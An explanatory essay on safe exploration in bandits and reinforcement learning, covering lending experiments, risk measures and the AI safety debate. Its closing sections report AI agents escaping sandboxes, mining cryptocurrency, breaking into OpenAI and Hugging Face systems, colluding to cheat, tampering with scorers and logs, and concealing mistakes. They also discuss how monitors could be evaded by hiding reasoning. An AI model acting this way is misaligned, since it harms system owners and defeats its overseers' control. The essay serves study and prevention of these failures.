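*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar bet that returns +50% or −40%, in which the learner chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake. Staking everything maximises expected wealth. The paper reports that agents trained with PPO, one of the standard algorithms in the Safety Gym tests, lost money over time, though less than they would have by staking everything.

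Smaller stakes can turn the first bet into a good one. If the investor stakes a fraction $f$ of their wealth each round, one win and one loss together multiply wealth by $(1+0.6f)(1-0.5f)$. This product is above 1 only if $f$ is less than a third, and it is highest when $f$ is one sixth, where wealth typically grows by about 0.4% a round.

A bandit algorithm can account for compounding if the designer changes how it scores payoffs. Staking everything has an average payoff of +0.05 when scored by percentage return, so the learner prefers it to holding cash. When the score is the logarithm of the growth factor, a win counts as 0.47 and a loss as −0.69, for an average of −0.11, and the learner will eventually give up the bet. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead estimates the long-run growth rate directly from observed rewards and lets the designer choose how much weight to give it relative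 to expected reward.

Losing everything scores minus infinity on a logarithmic scale, so confidence bounds that assume a known range of payoffs no longer apply unless the designer caps the stake.

### Running out of money

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies a learner that must stop as soon as its budget reaches zero. Even an option with a positive average payoff can ruin such a learner. If an investment gains 1 unit 55% of the time and loses 1 unit otherwise, an investor who starts with 10 units and repeats it forever has a 13% chance of ruin. If the investor first loses 5 units trying other options, the chance rises to 37%. An ordinary regret bound would count those 5 units like any other loss.

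Avoiding ruin does not always require a new objective. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, a delivery robot earns about 89 points per trip on a short route, with a 1% chance of destruction each time, and 80 points on a safe route. The short route has the higher average for a single trip, but the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 trips or more. Counting the total over more rounds doesn't help with the compounding bet, where staking everything maximises expected final wealth however many rounds there are.

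### Penalising variation

Investors often use a criterion called mean-variance, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, applied it to bandit problems. Arm $i$, with average payoff $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, gets the score

$$\mathrm{MV}_i = \sigma_i^2 - \rho\,\mu_i,$$

and the best arm is the one with the lowest score. The designer chooses the risk tolerance $\rho$.

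A steady fund has a mean return of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a volatile fund has a mean return of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Each fund's score is its variance minus $\rho$ times its mean, and a lower score is better. With $\rho = 1$, the steady fund is better because it scores 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49 and the volatile fund scores 0.16 − 0.6 = −0.44. With $\rho = 2$, the scores are −0.99 and −1.04, so the volatile fund is better.

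Their first algorithm, MV-LCB, changes what the learner looks for but still explores optimistically. It subtracts a confidence radius from each arm's estimated score and plays the arm with the lowest result. A fund that the learner has barely tried looks attractive because it might turn out to be steady. With $\rho = 1$ and a run of 1,000 rounds, the radius after 50 tries of an arm is about 2.2, more than twice the full range of possible scores (−1 to 0). MV-LCB is designed to find a low-risk arm eventually, but it does little to limit risk while it searches.

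Exploration also creates variation. If one fund always pays 0 and another always pays 1, neither varies, but an investor who alternates between them has payoffs with a variance of 0.25. Sani and colleagues call this added variance "exploration risk". With $\rho = 0$, both funds have the same score, so MV-LCB keeps dividing its plays between them and the added variance never goes away.

Their second algorithm, ExpExp, tests every arm equally and then commits to the one with the best score. For $K$ arms and $n$ rounds, its expected regret per round is at most $2K/n^{1/3}$ on any problem. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, it tests for about 160 rounds, and the bound is 0.19. Vakili and Zhao (2016) later proved in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* that no algorithm can make worst-case regret per round shrink faster than $1/n^{1/3}$. In ordinary bandit problems,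 regret per round can shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so learning to limit variation is harder than learning to maximise the average.

Mean-variance has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. It penalises unusually large gains as much as unusually large losses. Sani and colleagues also measure variation within a single run, so an investor who picks one of the two constant funds at random and keeps it forever has no variation, despite a 50% chance of earning nothing.

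### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) considers only bad outcomes. At a level of 5%, it is the average payoff in the worst 5% of cases. At a level of 100% it is the ordinary average, and as the level approaches zero it approaches the worst case. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, give the general formula for a payoff $X$, written here with level $q$:

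$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(X) = \sup_{\nu}\left\{\nu - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\nu - X,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

Suppose an investment gains 10 in 90% of cases, loses 20 in 8% and loses 70 in 2%. Its mean is +6. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 2% that lose 70 and another 3% that lose 20, so its CVaR is

$$\frac{2\times(-70) + 3\times(-20)}{5} = -40.$$

A second investment gains 4 in 95% of cases and loses 6 in the rest. Its mean is lower than the first's, at +3.5, but its CVaR is higher, at −6, so a learner that maximises CVaR chooses it.

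Such a learner has to estimate the rarest results from very little data. There is a 13% chance that 100 tries of the first investment include no loss of 70, and its CVaR would then probably look like about −20. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a general confidence radius for such measures. For CVaR at 5%, the radius shrinks to the size of the noise in a single payoff only after about 220 million tries of one arm. They expect that better proofs could reduce the constants, and narrower bounds for CVaR already exist.

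Keramati and colleagues' algorithm is also optimistic. It treats the worst recorded results as if they had been the best possible payoff. After $n$ tries, it does this to a fraction $c/\sqrt{n}$ of the results, where $c$ is a constant. With $c = 0.5$ and 100 tries, the fraction is 5%. If the results match the first investment's true frequencies, this 5% includes both losses of 70, so the algorithm estimates a CVaR of −20 instead of −40.

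This helped the learner find low-risk policies faster in simulations of machine replacement, diabetes and HIV treatment. But Keramati and colleagues distinguish their goal from safe exploration, and recommend the method when bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. Thompson sampling is an alternative to optimism. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) used versions of it to introduce the first algorithms proved to reach the best possible long-run regret for CVaR.

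The designer still has to choose $\rho$ or $q$. Tan and colleagues list this choice as an open problem, along with the question of which risk measure suits which application.

### A guarantee on money received

A company can't make a debt payment with expected revenue, so *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, by Du, Wang and Huang, applies the conservative constraint to the payoffs the learner has actually received. Its financial example is an investor who can always leave money in a bank deposit but wants to try other investments.

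The algorithm, GenCB, turns any standard bandit algorithm into a conservative one. Before each experiment, it checks whether the total earned would still be at least $1-\alpha$ times what the default would have earned, even if the experiment earned nothing. If so, the standard algorithm chooses an arm. Otherwise, GenCB plays the default.

If the default earns 0.7 per round and $\alpha = 0.05$, the required average is 0.665, and 19 default rounds build enough surplus to cover one experiment that earns nothing. If the experiment earns 1 instead, the budget immediately rises by 0.335, almost as much as ten default rounds would add. Conservative UCB would not count a single success toward the budget.

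The constraint holds with certainty, not just with high probability, because the check uses no statistical estimates. The cost of caution also stays bounded however long the run lasts. For ordinary bandits, ignoring constants, it is

$$\frac{H\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0(\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0)}\left[\ln\frac{H}{\alpha\mu_0(\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0)}\right]^2,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the default's payoff, $\Delta_0$ is its gap to the best arm, and $H$ is the sum of $1/\Delta_i$ over the inferior arms. In one of the paper's test settings, with 24 arms whose averages are evenly spaced from 0.8 down to 0.2, this comes to about 320,000 units of payoff.

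In tests with simulated payoffs of 0 or 1, unrestricted algorithms fell below the required level early on, while GenCB stayed near or above it. GenCB also had significantly lower regret than Conservative UCB because it played the default less often.

The certainty depends on the assumptions that the default's payoff is known and that no payoff is ever below zero. To keep payoffs from being negative, an investor has to score a stock by the money it returns, including the original stake. A deposit of 100 at 3% interest then pays 103, and $\alpha = 0.1$ allows a shortfall of 10.3, more than three years' interest. To protect the original 100, the investor would need an $\alpha$ of at most 0.029.

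Du and colleagues also extended the method to mean-variance, with the sign reversed so that a higher score is better. Their MV-CUCB algorithm must keep its running score above $1-\alpha$ times the default's. The total loss from caution again stays bounded as the run gets longer. Because switching to the default can add variation, the theorem requires $\alpha\rho\mu_0 > 2$.

This condition leaves little room for risk aversion. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\mu_0 = 0.7$, $\rho$ must be above 57. Since the variance of payoffs between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, even the largest reduction in variance is then worth less than 0.0044 in average payoff. In the simulation shown in the main paper, MV-CUCB stayed close to the required level, while an unrestricted learner did worse at first. The theorem doesn't apply to that simulation because it used $\rho = 10$.

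### A bank learns only from the loans it makes

Lending is an exploration problem because a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If its model wrongly rejects a group of reliable borrowers, the bank collects no data that could correct the mistake. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, propose an optimistic remedy for neural networks. Their method adds the current applicants to the training data as though they had all repaid, retrains the model, and uses the retrained model to decide. The bank then rejects an applicant only if the earlier data outweigh the optimistic label.

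The bank also needs to know how many such loans it can afford. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans of 1 unit each, earns 10% on each loan that is repaid and loses 60% on each default. With a default rate of 5%, it earns

$$950\times 0.10 - 50\times 0.60 = 65.$$

If the bank is willing to risk a tenth of this, its exploration budget is 6.5. When every new borrower might default, the bank risks 0.6 on each loan, so it can make 10 exploratory loans. If it knows that at most 30% of the new borrowers will default, the expected loss per loan is at most $0.3\times0.6 - 0.7\times0.1 = 0.11$, and it can make 59 loans.

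The bank could learn this from its first ten loans. If all ten borrowers repay, the bank can be 95% confident that the default rate is below 26%. But even if the true rate is 15%, the chance that all ten will repay is only 20%.

This budget limits only expected losses. With 59 loans and a true default rate of 30%, the bank has about an even chance of losing more than 6.5. To keep that chance below 5%, it could make only 33 loans, and this assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession, many of them may default together.

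### How lenders have explored in practice

Lenders have run experiments like this with real applicants. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) reports an experiment with a bank in the Philippines that scored applicants from 0 to 100. The software rejected everyone below 31 and approved everyone above 59. It approved applicants between those limits at random, with a probability of 60% for scores up to 45 and 85% for higher ones. Staff then checked each application before lending.

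The random group had 1,601 applicants, and the software approved 1,272. The loans averaged $225 and lasted about three months. A third of borrowers paid late at some point, and the bank wrote off 7.4% of the loans. The bank could use the results to revise its scoring model.

Karlan and Zinman had earlier studied a South African lender whose managers thought its staff were too cautious, in *Expanding Credit Access* (2007). Loan officers first divided rejected applicants into 705 clearly bad risks, who were never reconsidered, and 787 marginal cases. Software then chose 325 of the marginal cases at random and recommended approving them. Staff made only 53% of those loans, partly because their pay depended on repayment.

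The marginal loans appeared profitable, although less so than ordinary ones. Lending to all 325 applicants might not have been, because staff had picked the ones they trusted most. The price of the loans also made exploration easier. A borrower repaid about 1,470 for every 1,000 borrowed over four months. Ignoring running costs, the lender would break even if 32% of borrowers defaulted and repaid nothing, compared with 14% for the bank in the earlier example.

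A Nigerian digital lender limited the size of its loans instead of excluding the riskiest applicants. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes an experiment in which the lender automatically approved half of 46,937 new applicants, whatever their credit score. The lender capped first loans at randomly chosen amounts between about $2.75 and $35.75, and only customers who repaid on time could borrow again. If every automatically approved applicant had borrowed $35.75 and repaid nothing, the lender would have lost about $840,000 on first loans.

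With this design, the lender can find mistakes anywhere in the scoring model, while the Philippine bank could learn nothing new about applicants who scored below 31. However, someone who repays $3 may not repay $300, so the lender still has to learn about larger loans separately.

None of these loss limits protects borrowers, and a lender that counts only repayments would miss how loans affect their well-being. In the Philippine experiment, access to loans slightly reduced a combined measure of well-being. In South Africa, applicants whom the software recommended for approval were more likely to keep their jobs and less likely to go hungry, but they had more symptoms of stress and depression.

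### Why trading needs separate limits

Trading requires less exploration than lending in one respect. An investor can see a stock's price without owning it, so past prices show roughly what a small purchase would have earned. But the investor can learn only by trading how far a large order would move the price and whether anyone would accept it.

Simulations on past prices can also mislead investors who test many strategies. Suppose 100 independent strategies are all worthless, with yearly returns that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10%. The best of them will typically show a gain of about 25% in a one-year test. There is even less evidence about how the risk-aware algorithms described above would perform in trading. Papers often motivate them with portfolio choice, but the tests used artificial payoffs or simulated problems in medicine, farming and machine maintenance.

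A position limit caps how much a trader or program can hold in one investment. An investor who puts at most 1% of their capital into a stock, without borrowing, can lose at most 1% of their capital on it. The limit doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely a loss is, so it still works when the learner's model is wrong. It also stops a learner from using a year of good results to justify one enormous bet, which a cumulative budget would allow.

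The cap has to apply to the possible loss, which can exceed the amount invested. For example, an investor who sells borrowed shares loses money when the price rises, and the price has no upper limit. Total losses also need a limit, because many small positions can lose money at once or one after another.

In a staged roll-out, a firm starts a new strategy with little money and adds more only if the results are acceptable. The Nigerian lender did much the same with each borrower. A staged roll-out lets the firm discover common faults cheaply, including software errors that no bandit model covers, but it is less useful against rare faults. If a strategy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on any trading day, there is a 78% chance that it won't crash during a trial year of 250 days. The firm would then add money before it had seen the main risk.

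## How does this bear on the safe-exploration problem in AI safety?

Dose-escalation rules and position limits each control one kind of action. AI safety researchers worry about systems that can act in so many ways that nobody could list everything that might go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named safe exploration as one of five problems that researchers could already work on.

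"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The paper asks how to keep a learner's experiments from causing harm that outweighs the long-term value of what it learns. It suggests that it should often be possible to predict which actions are dangerous, even with little information. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little knowledge to see which is safer.

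Amodei and colleagues treat safe exploration as a separate problem from giving a system the wrong objective. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for not seeing any mess, it may learn to cover messes up, and more knowledge won't make it stop. In safe exploration, the designer has specified the right objective and the harm comes from the learner's ignorance, so a robot that understood electricity would leave an electrical socket alone.

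### Why a good explorer can do more harm

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" names epsilon-greedy and R-max as unsafe exploration methods. Epsilon-greedy sometimes chooses actions at random, and R-max is optimistic about untried actions, but neither includes any means of avoiding danger. A cleaning robot running R-max would plan a route to an electrical socket it had not yet tested.

They suspect that a more sophisticated method, which commits to one exploratory policy for many steps, could do even more harm. Suppose the robot can reach the socket only by making ten particular moves in a row, with four moves available each time. A robot that moves at random has about one chance in a million of doing this in its first ten moves, while one that commits to exploring that corner of the room gets there on its first attempt. This persistence also makes such methods good at learning, because a random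 explorer would almost never find anything useful ten moves away.

Engineers can often program a safeguard for each known danger. For example, a helicopter that learns to fly might switch to a fixed climbing routine whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if the designers know every possible serious failure in advance, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list them all for a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

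They describe six lines of research that might do better, and most of the methods covered so far fit into one of them.

| Line of research | How it limits harm | Related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive criteria | Gives more weight to rare bad results | Mean-variance and CVaR bandits |
| Demonstrations | Starts from expert behaviour and limits departures from it | The budget rule; StepMix with a baseline learned from records |
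| Simulated exploration | Moves the mistakes into a model | SOOPER's practice in a learned model |
| Bounded exploration | Allows free experiments only where the worst result is limited or reversible | SafeOpt; the Mars rover that keeps a way back |
| Trusted policy oversight | Allows only actions from which a trusted policy could recover | Recovery policies; SOOPER's mid-episode takeover |
| Human oversight | Checks risky actions with a person first | Agents that ask a mentor |

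The fit is loose for the budget rule, which limits how much reward the learner gives up and not how differently it behaves.

Amodei and colleagues also saw two difficulties with human oversight. The learner has to judge which of its actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Plaut and colleagues avoid both difficulties in their mentor theorems by assuming that the agent can recognise unfamiliar cases and that the mentor answers immediately.

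### A robot that must stay dry

The 2016 paper suggested building a set of toy environments whose dangers a clever learner could predict. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides such a set, with nine small grids that illustrate eight safety problems. In the grid for safe exploration, a robot has to cross an island to a goal. It loses 1 point per step, gains 50 at the goal, and breaks if it enters the water. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water, which it is supposed to keep above zero both during and after training.

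Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. They ran each agent 20 times and left out the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times during training. Neither had a mechanism for using the distance reading, so they ignored it.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that algorithms with no safety mechanism learn about a danger by encountering it. A shield with a correct map of the island would have kept the robot out of the water from the first step.

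The paper's distinction between robustness and specification problems has aged better. In a robustness problem, the reward matches what the designer wants, but something makes it hard to earn. In a specification problem, the reward differs from what the designer wants. For example, one of the grids gives a boat 3 points for each arrow it crosses in the right direction, and the agents learned to go back and forth over the same arrow instead of completing the course.

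Leike and colleagues class safe exploration as a robustness problem. They argue that robustness problems tend to correct themselves because any agent gets more reward by overcoming them, whereas an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They therefore suggest giving specification problems higher priority.

This argument is weak for safe exploration. The island robot corrected itself only after more than 100 accidents, and the simulator supplied a new robot each time. An incentive to avoid a danger has no effect until the learner has some information about that danger, and by then the harm may already have happened.

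### Exploring for this attempt or for later ones

In 2019 and 2020, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah argued online about what "safe exploration" should mean. Shah distinguished two activities that people call exploration. Across-episode exploration means varying behaviour between training attempts so that the learning algorithm can find out what works. Within-episode exploration means gathering information during one attempt to do better in that same attempt. Shah's example was a system that played the video game Dota and checked how much health a certain monster had in the current game.

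In the clinic for chronic illness, a doctor explores within an episode by using a blood test to help choose this patient's next drug, and across episodes by giving this patient an untested drug for the sake of later patients.

A learner that maximises each patient's results will order the blood test without an added incentive. That goal gives it no such reason to try the untested drug, so the designer has to add exploration through a method such as UCB1's bonus or epsilon-greedy's random choices. Hubinger's *Exploring safe exploration* (2020) argues that current safe-exploration research is about this added exploration, which often makes the learner do worse in the current attempt. On this view, the research aims to reduce the reward lost by exploring.

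Hubinger proposed this definition to replace one that equates safe exploration with preventing accidental mistakes. Engineers count any unintended failure as an accident, so that definition would cover most of AI safety. An accident could instead mean a failure that the system itself didn't intend, but then avoiding accidents is just part of being competent, and Hubinger doubts that this is a safety problem at all.

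Shah replied that machine learning researchers already used the term for accidental mistakes, and that a second meaning would cause confusion. Shah agreed that the definition wouldn't suit very powerful systems but thought it made sense for a self-driving car that has to learn without any collisions. The engineers know what a collision is and can build that knowledge into training. When Shah asked for a case that one definition covered and the other didn't, Hubinger had none, having doubted from the start that "accidental mistake" had one clear meaning.

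Alex Ray, who helped design the Safety Gym benchmark, commented as Aray and predicted that the boundaries between episodes would eventually disappear, since people learn without them. The two kinds of exploration would then merge. Ray also expected no sharp line between accidents and acceptable behaviour, since a robot arm can avoid every crash and still move in ways that wear it out. Hubinger agreed that episode boundaries might fade, but expected it to still matter whether the training process rewards a given piece of exploration.

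Another commenter suggested that safe exploration is simply learning with low regret, because a catastrophe would dominate total regret. But if an untested button might be a trap, no learner can guarantee low regret without outside information, as the earlier example showed. The commenter doesn't explain where that information would come from.

### Exploring to reach a goal or to check it

Hubinger was more concerned about systems that explore competently in pursuit of the wrong goal. For example, a system might learn to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to look for the exit or to look for the arrow, and its designer can't tell which from its training scores. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, a system that looks for arrows will explore skilfully until it finds the arrow. It has no reason to try both places to find out which one its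 designer meant. Exploration makes such a system better at pursuing its goal but doesn't correct the goal.

Shah answered that a system uncertain about its goal would investigate it, because that information would be valuable, just like information about the maze. Hubinger agreed in principle. But somebody would have to decide which goals the system should consider and how likely each one is, and Hubinger didn't see how to build such a system or verify that a trained one worked this way.

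Shah also objected to using one name for both concerns. A learner's accidental mistakes during exploration and its attempts to deceive or hurt people seemed to Shah to be almost unrelated problems. The methods in the earlier sections support this view. A conservative constraint or a safe set limits the damage that a learner does through ignorance, and both rely on the designer having defined reward and harm correctly. Hubinger even suggested that learning under constraints is more a way to state the objective better than a way to explore safely, because the constraints are part of what the designer asks for.

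### How a language-model agent explores

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run code or search the web. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, describes a cycle in which the agent attempts tasks, a reward stage scores each attempt, and a training stage adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

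A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task differ, and this variation provides exploration across episodes. Within a single attempt, an agent can also read files, try commands and learn about the computer it is using. It can follow a plan for many steps, so its behaviour is closer to the coherent exploration that worried Amodei and colleagues than to a series of random moves.

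Language models have an advantage over the cleaning robot because they learn from text that describes most ordinary dangers, so they can know about a danger before encountering it. This should make harm from simple ignorance less common, although an agent can still be wrong about the particular system it is working on.

Developers usually run the attempts in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. This is a form of bounded exploration. Even if an agent deletes every file in its sandbox, the next attempt starts with a fresh copy. Resets and bounded losses are realistic assumptions as long as the agent can't affect anything outside the sandbox.

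Two recent reports describe AI agents acting outside their sandboxes. During training, the agent ROME took unauthorised actions beyond its intended sandbox, including using its developer's processors to mine cryptocurrency. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models escaped their isolated test environments in July 2026 and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

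ROME's behaviour arose in training, but the OpenAI incident happened during evaluation, when developers measure what a model can do, so the agents weren't exploring for a learning algorithm. However, OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the evaluation.

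In September 2026, OpenAI published six further reports of concerning behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, also describe cases from training, including one in which models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.

The July incident also shows how episode boundaries can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised channel to help one another cheat. One agent's discovery could therefore help hundreds of others without any change to the model. Most of the theory in the earlier sections assumes that information passes between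 episodes only through the learning algorithm.

### What conservative methods would need

The conservative methods rely on a baseline that the designer trusts, a measurement of the outcome, a limit on how bad one action can be, and valid confidence bounds. A clinic with a standard treatment meets these conditions at least reasonably well, but an agent with open-ended tools meets them much less well.

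One possible baseline is the previous version of the model. Its developers know its average score on test tasks, but that score doesn't show how it behaves in situations the tests left out. Another is doing nothing, which earns zero reward. The conservative constraint then requires the learner to earn at least 90% of zero, which is zero. If rewards can't be negative, every action satisfies this constraint, so it provides no protection. If rewards can be negative, doing nothing adds nothing to the exploration budget, so the learner can never take a first risky action.

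Doing nothing isn't always safe. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box isn't being passive. A coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable.

Measuring the outcome is just as difficult. ROME's developers say their first warning came from a firewall, not from their training curves. A rule that limited losses in task score would not have covered this kind of harm, because the tasks didn't measure it. To treat the problem as a constrained MDP, the developers would first need a separate score for harm.

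Automated monitors could supply one. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they train with tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This is a favourable test, since OpenAI already knew what had happened. Amodei and colleagues warned that safety checks based on machine learning can fail silently on unfamiliar inputs. If developers also used the monitor's output as a cost in training, an agent might learn to avoid writing down incriminating reasoning instead of avoiding the harm.

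A task score may range from 0 to 1, but the damage an agent can do to other people's systems is unbounded. Restricting the agent's access limits that damage, much as a position limit in trading limits exposure to losses. An agent that can't reach a payroll system can't corrupt it, so nobody has to estimate how likely the agent is to try.

The comparison no longer holds when the agent can act on the computers that enforce the limit. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to manipulate both the automatic scorer and the records of their own actions. The theorems in the earlier sections treat the measurements and the limits as fixed, so they don't cover a learner that can tamper with them.

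Confidence bounds may be the hardest requirement to meet. SafeOpt and the mentor algorithm from Plaut and colleagues both assume that similar cases have similar results. But a computer command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by only one character from a command that deletes everything. With a Lipschitz constant large enough to allow for this, an algorithm could certify almost nothing as safe.

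The alternative is to count harmful events directly, but this requires a very large number of attempts. If an agent does serious harm in one attempt out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 attempts would show no such harm about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, developers would need about 300,000 attempts without harm. ROME's developers trained it on more than a million recorded attempts, and at a rate of one in 100,000, a million attempts would include about ten harmful ones. Training changes the model, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

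### Exploration gone wrong, or a flawed objective?

Amodei and colleagues' definition suggests that we can tell whether these incidents were failures of exploration by asking whether an agent that knew all the consequences of its actions would still have taken them. If it would have, the objective was at fault. Otherwise, the cause was ignorance, and safer exploration could help.

ROME's behaviour could plausibly have been exploration that went wrong. No prompt asked for the unauthorised actions and the tasks didn't require them, so random variation between attempts may have produced them. If training had rewarded them, they should have become more common over time, but ROME's developers found that the violations came and went without any clear pattern. This is weak evidence, because the firewall may have missed some violations.

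The developers call the actions "instrumental side effects", which suggests that the actions served some purpose. The developers don't identify one, and it is hard to see how mining cryptocurrency would help with tasks that didn't need it. Still, full knowledge might not have prevented the mining, because an objective that counts only whether a task is complete ignores who pays for the computing power. Amodei and colleagues would class the mining as a negative side effect, a problem caused by a faulty objective.

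The evidence for a flawed objective is stronger in the OpenAI incident. Cheating became more common during training, and training reinforced it. In about 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI also quotes an agent's reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised but might still lead to a solution, though other agents refused to take part. An agent that goes ahead after recognising that an action is probably forbidden doesn't lack information about the rules.

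Ignorance did play a part, though. Many agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating but continued for days because they expected the scorer to check how they had found them, which the version OpenAI used didn't do. If they had known this, they could have submitted the answers and stopped. That would still have been cheating, but it might have prevented much of the intrusion. This also illustrates Hubinger's complaint about the word "accident", because the mistake was days of wasted effort relative to the agents' apparent goal, but the break-in for OpenAI's engineers.

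The independent evidence from METR and Redwood is limited. Nearly all their data came from a single week in July, so the account of what happened in training is OpenAI's own. They also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Weak security is a further explanation, compatible with either reading. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI told them it blames both insufficient controls and models that improved faster than it predicted. A secure sandbox would have contained the harm whether it came from careless exploration or a flawed objective. That is a good reason to improve sandboxes first, but we still wouldn't know what the agents would do with access that their developers gave them deliberately.

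In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It is also changing the training objective by expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward the agent for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

Stopping matters because many of the tasks may have had no legitimate solution. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised channel. If solving a task scores 1, and failing and stopping both score 0, any chance of success makes another attempt look better than stopping. Unlike the clinic, which has its standard treatment, the agent has no safe choice that still earns something.

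If stopping scores 0.3, an attempt is worth making only if it has more than a 30% chance of success. But an agent would then also give up on a legitimate task that it could solve one time in five. To avoid this, the grader would have to give credit for stopping only when the task is impossible, and the developers may not know which tasks are impossible.

Similar incidents have occurred at other companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including fabricated results, escapes from test environments and actions users didn't want. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then test whether a behaviour became more common because training rewarded it, which they can't determine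 from firewall alerts alone.
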